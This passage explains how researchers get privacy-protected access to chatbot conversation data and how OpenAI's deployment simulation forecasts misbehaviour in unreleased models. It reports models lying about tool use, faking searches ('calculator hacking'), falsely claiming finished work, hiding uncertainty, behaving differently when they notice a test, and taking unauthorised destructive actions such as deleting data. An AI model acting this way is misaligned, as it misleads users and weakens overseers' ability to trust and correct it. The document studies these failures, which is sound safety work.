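Many agencies design this access around the Five Safes framework. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), it began as a description of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, where Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) let researchers use confidential survey records. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, presents it as a tool for designing access to sensitive data. The table applies its five questions to an imaginary study of how often Dana's chatbot invents searches.

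| Control | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | An ethics board approves the study |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | They take a course and sign a contract with penalties |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | They work on a computer with no internet connection |
| Safe data | Could the data itself reveal someone? | Software removes names and account links |
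| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | Staff reject figures that cover too few users |

*Using the Five Safes* explains that an agency can design each control separately but has to judge all five together. When anyone can download a file, as with WildChat, nobody controls who uses it, for what purpose or where, so all the protection has to come from the data itself. The records can be far more detailed if trained researchers use them in a locked room.

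### Research data centres

The US Census Bureau opened its first research data centre in Boston in 1994, and there are now about thirty, mostly at universities. Researchers apply with a detailed proposal and must show that their project would bring some benefit to the Bureau's own work. They also pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can lead to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Once approved, they can analyse individual records on the centre's computers but can't take anything away until staff have checked it.

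The checkers apply the rules for published tables, such as minimum counts (the ONS normally wants at least ten people behind each figure). They also look for results that describe one person. An average over 5,000 people is usually safe, but the highest income among them is one person's income. They also have to check each new table against earlier ones to prevent differencing.

Approval often takes six months or more, and longer if a second agency owns some of the data. Researchers may have to travel to a centre, and they may have to pay fees if their university doesn't help to fund one.

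The known breaches at such centres are mostly minor, though others may have gone unnoticed. Felix Ritchie, who helped develop the Five Safes at the ONS, has argued that researchers are much more likely to make mistakes or take shortcuts than to try to identify anyone. The best-known misuse of data by an academic happened without these controls. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app. Once the data had left Facebook's servers, little but his promise protected it, and he passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

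Some newer systems don't let researchers see the records at all. OpenSAFELY, which covers about 58 million patients of England's health service, gives researchers dummy data to write their programs with. It then runs the programs on the real records, and trained staff check the results. It keeps a public log of every program it runs, so outsiders can see what each team asked.

### OpenAI's data clean room

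One part of OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT required data on users' occupations and education. Linking a person's employment record to their chats creates a record more sensitive than either alone. The HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes the researchers' use of a data clean room, in which an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only aggregate queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the minimum group size as 100 users.

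Suppose Dana, a ferry engineer, was in the sample. The researchers could have learned what share of engineers' messages concerned work, but not the share for ferry engineers in her town, because that group is smaller than the minimum size allowed for a query. The minimum doesn't prevent differencing, which means subtracting the result of one query from another to learn about a group too small to query directly. Whoever approves the queries can prevent this by comparing each request with earlier ones.

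Chatterji and colleagues used the clean room to obtain one of the study's main results, which is that educated people in highly paid professional jobs use ChatGPT more for work. The study was still not independent, because OpenAI staff co-wrote it. The clean room also couldn't correct mistakes in the data it received, such as a message that the classifier had wrongly labelled as work.

### Anthropic's pilot

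In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The groups wrote questions for Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly named Clio, and received its clusters and counts but never saw any conversations.

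The work began in February and went through these stages:

1. Anthropic chose groups with expertise it lacked and with which it already had a relationship. It sent them a guide to the tool and signed an agreement with each.
2. Each group proposed its questions and settings. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put them into a form the tool could run and assessed the legal risk.
3. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, where the groups could compare the answers with the transcripts. They then had a last chance to revise their questions.
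4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version by the standards they apply to the company's own research.
5. Anthropic drew a separate random sample for each group from a fixed period in April and May, and ran the tool at its own expense.
6. Its staff read every cluster and removed or edited some before passing on the rest, with a brief reason for each change.
7. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft with Anthropic.

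| Group | Sample of about 250,000 conversations from | Open-ended clusters edited or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming agent | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures exclude the question for which Anthropic withheld all results. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a new model's release and came from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

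Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for risks to users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential company information, and inaccuracies in the research. Otherwise the groups were free to publish, even if the findings embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool. The clusters are also public, so other researchers can check the groups' arithmetic or draw different conclusions.

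### What the groups found

In November, the Stanford group published its full paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It reports that 56% of the tasks people brought to Claude were consequential or high-stakes, meaning that they affect other people, are hard to undo, or could do serious financial or legal damage. Anthropic's summary overstates the share by saying that "over half of Claude conversations" involved such tasks. The tool found no task to rate in 34% of conversations, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.66 × 0.56). The figures for high-stakes tasks support this reading. They make up 12% of rated tasks, or 7.9% of all conversations, close to the 7.8% found with a separate screening question.

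In 72% of conversations, the user led the work and Claude assisted. About half of all conversations contained what Shao and colleagues call friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down. Hallucination, where the model makes something up, was the source of friction in 8.3% of that half, or about 4% of all conversations. This is the study's closest figure to a rate of misconduct, but it leaves out inventions that caused no trouble during the chat, such as the false claim that Dana believed.

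Anthropic has given only early results from the other two groups. Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This correlation doesn't show whether Claude's warmth made users more positive or the reverse.

METR had Claude guess how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those guesses with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. Newer models seemed to save more time. To check the guesses, METR compared them with known times from an earlier study of programmers and found a correlation. This does not rule out a consistent error, because if every guess were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect but the apparent saving would double. Such guesses would still rank the models correctly.

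### Testing questions on ten conversations

The pilot's weakest point was probably the accuracy of the labels. The outside groups could refine their questions only on WildChat, because every new set of results from Claude's traffic would have needed another privacy review.

Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten WildChat conversations by comparing Claude Haiku 4.5's answers with their own hand labels. Agreement was 56% at first, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100%. Because they tuned the wording to these ten conversations, the final score is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations. Even ten correct answers on fresh conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of 74%.

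They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the categories:

H_norm = H / log K,

where H is the entropy of the answers and K is the number of categories. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The question about how much was at stake scored 0.75. This rules out a question that gives nearly everyone the same answer, but a program that chose labels at random would score almost 1.

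Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check any labels against Claude's conversations. METR could check labels against transcripts in an earlier study of coding agents, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). Someone read 100 messages that the software had classed as typed by a person, all from the most advanced user, and found no obvious errors. If nobody is allowed to read even a sample this small, a mistake that would take an afternoon to find can remain in the results permanently.

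At a research data centre, sworn researchers could read a few hundred flagged conversations in a supervised room and take away only an error rate. Ideally, the users would have agreed to this. Reading conversations would reveal more about people's private lives than reading census codes does, so fewer people should be allowed to do it. But providers already let contractors read conversations to improve their products.

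### Who controls the study

Anthropic drew the samples, ran the tool and decided which results to release. A statistical agency does much of this too, but Anthropic has more reason to care what the researchers find because the data describes its own product.

| | Research data centre | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | Agency, after an open application | Anthropic, from groups it already knew |
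| What researchers can see | Individual records | Cluster descriptions and counts |
| Who runs the analysis | The researchers | Anthropic |
| Who approves the results | Agency staff | Anthropic staff |
| Can another team repeat the analysis on the same records? | Usually, if approved | No |

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the samples were random. There is no sign that they weren't, but honest mistakes happen. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers studying misinformation left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. An outside researcher discovered the gap because the data didn't match another report Facebook had published. Researchers have no second source of that kind for data about Claude's users.

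The removed clusters are another source of uncertainty, and the two accounts of them differ. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its rules, and that they calculated all their statistics from the rest. Anthropic says it removed or edited cluster descriptions. It says it shared most of the descriptions about misuse, withholding only those that described how users had bypassed its safeguards.

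If 4.28% of conversations really were missing from every statistic, the effect on common behaviour would be small. The true rate of friction would lie between 47.6% and 51.9%, depending on whether none or all of the missing conversations contained friction. But for something that occurs in 0.1% of the remaining conversations, the true rate could be as high as 4.4%. Anthropic says it withheld successful attempts to get round safeguards, which are rare, so outsiders can't use this data to measure them.

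The Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what to share, and Anthropic mentions no outside body that could overrule it. Britain has a more independent arrangement for government data. According to *What is the Five Safes framework*, the Five Safes helped shape the research provisions of the Digital Economy Act. Under that Act, researchers and projects must be accredited by the UK Statistics Authority, not only by the department that holds the records.

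Meta's study of the 2020 US election had a similar weakness, although the academics had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta decided what the academics could learn about its systems. Stanford's researchers had more freedom to choose their questions, but they too depended on the company to explain how the tool worked.

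Letting another team repeat a study on the same conversations would also weaken the privacy protection. Anthropic argues that nobody can usefully combine its published studies to identify someone, because each covers a different sample and period. It says it would reconsider this view if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. Research on growing dependence would have to follow users over time. Agencies accept the extra risk and manage it by checking new results against old ones.

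The pilot excluded customers on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans and developers who use its API, so it can't show how often Claude falsely claims to have finished work when companies use it. Providers study such traffic themselves. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) links total ChatGPT use at public companies to their financial records. It labels messages automatically and groups job titles into broad classes. Microsoft's researchers worked in an "eyes-off" environment for *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). They could take out only totals, after a privacy review, and each total had to cover at least five users from five business customers. That minimum is much lower than OpenAI's 100 users, though most of Microsoft's groups were far larger. Outside researchers might be able to use the same safeguards, but business customers would probably have to agree first.

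Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest in taking part. It says the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and three studies took about six months to produce first results. Reviewing every cluster manually would be hard to sustain for thirty studies.

### Legal rights to data

In all the arrangements described so far, the company could have refused. By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from the largest online services. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern risks to society in the EU, such as harm to public health, to children or to fundamental rights.

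Researchers apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. If the regulator approves the request, the company has to provide the data. The company can ask for changes within 15 days, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to grant them. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and allow the regulator to require researchers to use a secure facility, much like a research data centre. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

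It is less clear whether Article 40 covers chatbots. It applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT is big enough, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for its search feature alone in the six months to September 2025. The Commission began to assess whether to designate it.

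The Act's definitions are a greater obstacle. An online platform must spread its users' information to the public, which a private chat doesn't do, and a search engine must search websites. A designation limited to ChatGPT's search feature might therefore exclude conversations in which the model didn't search. Dana's conversation interests researchers because her chatbot said it had checked the rules when it hadn't, but the lack of a search could also put the conversation outside the law. The Act applies more easily to chatbots built into designated platforms. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into Grok, the chatbot on X.

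The EU's AI Act lets regulators examine powerful models but gives outside researchers no similar right to conversation logs. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a duty to share data for research on online safety.

Users can give researchers their chat histories without the company's approval. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their own data, and ChatGPT lets users elsewhere export their histories too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected their 1,252 histories this way. A script in each volunteer's browser removed names and contact details before upload, and volunteers could withdraw later. Since the script can't recognise every revealing detail, the researchers keep the text private and plan small-scale controlled access to part of it. Academics may apply for a stated purpose, under an agreement that forbids them to identify anyone,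 pass the data on or use it commercially.

OpenAI had no control over the study's questions or which results were published. But the volunteers chose whether to take part, so the sample has the same kind of bias as other donated collections. It does include complete histories over several years, which would be needed to study dependence and were not available in Anthropic's pilot.

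## Replaying past conversations with a new model

Conversation logs, including the ChatGPT histories that volunteers donated, can only show how models already in use have behaved. Before releasing a new model, a provider wants to know how it will behave with the same users. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model answers messages that real users sent to an older one.

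### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each message and everything before it, and discard the old model's reply and whatever followed.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes a new reply. Its settings and tools are as close as possible to those of the real service.
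3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model grades every reply against a fixed definition of each known behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

Suppose Dana's provider is preparing a new model and samples her question about the medical examination. The software deletes the old chatbot's false claim to have checked the maritime rules, and the new model answers instead. If the new model also claims to have run a search that its tool record doesn't show, the grader counts the reply under "lying about tools", even though nobody wrote a test about ferries.

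The replay stops after one reply, which Dana never reads, so the researchers can't see how she would respond or whether she would come to depend on the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model, and the new model may imitate them. If the old model flattered a user for ten turns, for example, the new one might do the same.

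The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI included only users whose settings let it use their chats to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats and conversations from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and Codex, its programming agent. It also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons, so Dana's conversation would have been ineligible if she had uploaded her medical form.

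### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The older tests cover nine categories of forbidden content. Across these nine categories and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in 7.

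Part of that gap comes from ties. In three of their six misses, the older tests found no extremist content from either model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the older tests 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older tests 9, so neither did much better than chance.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the true number is 10.

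A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
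|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for using the simulation rather than assuming that old rates will continue. False claims about tools, like the one Dana received, became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The fourth row is a reason for caution in research on dependence, because the simulation forecast a slight fall in a behaviour that more than doubled.

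Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 behaviours, but its average score, which penalises a forecast more the less likely it made the observed number of cases, was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when rates change a lot, and nobody knows in advance which behaviours' rates will do so.

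The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found a mistake in each of the two comparisons, and each correction made the simulation look worse. Its advantage over the older tests shrank to a borderline result (p = 0.047), which they say should not count as confirmation.

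The same graders produced both the forecasts and the actual rates. If a grader wrongly flags replies equally often in the simulation and in real use, the forecast will still look accurate, so the match doesn't show that either rate is correct.

### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in its web browser and presents it as a search, would become rarer with GPT-5.4. But it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

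To find the cause, Williams and colleagues separated two possible sources of error: people may ask the new model different things from what they asked the old one, and the replay may not reproduce the conditions of the real service. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations removes the first source, so any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates must come from the replay conditions.

Those conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so they must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator forecast's error (21 ÷ 2.5). The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed.

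The other source of error may be harder to remove. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than it did between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. The researchers had drawn old conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

Before a release, a provider can check for faulty replay conditions by replaying its current model on that model's own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for the system card (the published safety report) of GPT-5.6, and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. It then compared simulated GPT-5.6 with simulated GPT-5.5, so that shared errors would largely cancel out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 would show about 30% fewer false reports of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty.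 The replays contained no calculator hacking. OpenAI did not correct for testing many behaviours at once, which makes a chance finding more likely.

OpenAI also did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. This omission matters because that check makes deployment simulation more informative than an ordinary test.

The automated audit has a better record on calculator hacking than the forecast. Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed the behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release. However, they already knew about the behaviour when they checked, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the audit never misses anything that occurs ten or more times, the researchers calculate that this result rules out any new misbehaviour in more than about 0.003%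 of conversations, or 20 cases in the sample.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Programming agents are harder to replay because one session may involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or calling other services. The files have usually changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the simulation is supposed to predict.

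Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated ending to each session and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the difference.

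In later tests with newer models and a newer judge, the figure was about 42%. The method still gave a useful warning that GPT-5.6 might more often take serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model.

### Whether models notice the replay

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

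| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Artificial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how people grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

Real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. By all three measures, the replays resembled real use much more than they resembled tests written to study alignment.

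This comparison was easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate model has to continue a conversation that another model began, and the change in style might reveal that the conversation is a replay.

Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of 54,218 replayed coding tasks. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between models rather than a flaw in the replay. Replays still seem far less recognisable than artificial tests. The rate was between 41% and 51% when the evaluator Apollo Research tested Astra in invented scenarios.

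Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these replays, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the difference, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor, so more of its awareness may go unrecorded.

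### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but anyone can download WildChat, a set of chats whose users agreed to their release. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could substitute for private conversations. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private traffic.

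For the three models that Williams and colleagues studied, forecasts made from WildChat conversations differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. About one WildChat forecast in twenty was wrong by more than a factor of 11. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time.

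That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. About two thirds of them have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Even so, the replays produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its actual rate, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those messages.

The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours related to tool use, including false reports of finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. They also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so a few extreme misses probably explain most of the 37-fold figure. Either way, WildChat is a poor basis for predicting how often a model will claim to have run a search when it hasn't.

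Outsiders can still send WildChat conversations to any company's model through its paid service, grade the replies and compare the models without seeing a private chat. They usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

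Sheahan and Carroll tried such a comparison on 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 conversations. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97).

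The judge may favour OpenAI's models, because they follow the same policies that shaped its training. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this risk. They repeated the grading with o3 as the judge and the ranking hardly changed, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. A judge from another company, or people who didn't know which model had written each reply, would be a better check. The agreement with Petri is some evidence against a strong bias. But nobody has compared the WildChat results for other companies' models with those companies' private traffic, so the threefold error may apply only to OpenAI's models.

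### What protects the people in the replayed conversations

The ChatGPT part of the study publishes only rates and statistical comparisons, from which a reader can learn almost nothing about any one user. But the candidate model and the graders had to process hundreds of thousands of real conversations to produce them. Dana's protection at that stage depends on her settings, the software that removes identifying details, and OpenAI's rules about who may open the data. Williams and colleagues say the removal is automatic but give no error rate.

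Redaction can also make the forecast less accurate. If the software replaced the name of Dana's disease with a label, the candidate model would answer a vaguer question than the one she asked. Any resulting difference would appear in the breakdown of errors as a fault in the replay conditions.

Replaying a conversation can leak private information in a way that reading it does not. A candidate model with live web access could put a disease the user mentioned into a search query, which would send it to another company. Simulated tools reduce this risk, but if the simulator can read from real network services, its queries may still contain private text.

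OpenAI also doesn't apply the rule of publishing only rates to its own employees' sessions. Its system cards include short summaries of individual coding sessions, such as one in which GPT-5.6 ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had not named.

Williams and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee for the published rates. They report the rates to one decimal place per 100,000 replies, and one case among 700,000 changes a rate by 0.14. Someone who knew the exact sample size and the grade of every other conversation could therefore work out whether the grader had flagged Dana's. Such an attacker is very unlikely to exist, but differential privacy would limit what even that person could learn. It would also let OpenAI track the total privacy loss as it publishes new rates with each model.

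The loss of accuracy would depend on how many categories one reply can count towards. Suppose OpenAI wanted a total ε of 1 for all 20 rates and took one reply from each conversation. If a reply could count towards every category, OpenAI would need to add Laplace noise with a scale of 20, which has a standard deviation of about 28 cases. That would hardly affect the roughly 1,450 flagged cases of lying about tools in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but it would obscure the 26 or so unsafe replies about self-harm. Limiting each reply to two categories would reduce the standard deviation to 2.8, which is less than the variation of about 5 that chance alone would cause in a count of 26.

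The guarantee would cover only the printed numbers, not the replays or the written findings that the audit gives staff. Running the replay and the graders inside a hardware enclave could keep staff from seeing the text, but the candidate model would have to run there too. Replaying synthetic user messages would expose less private text. Replaying WildChat would expose none, but forecasts based on it are less accurate.
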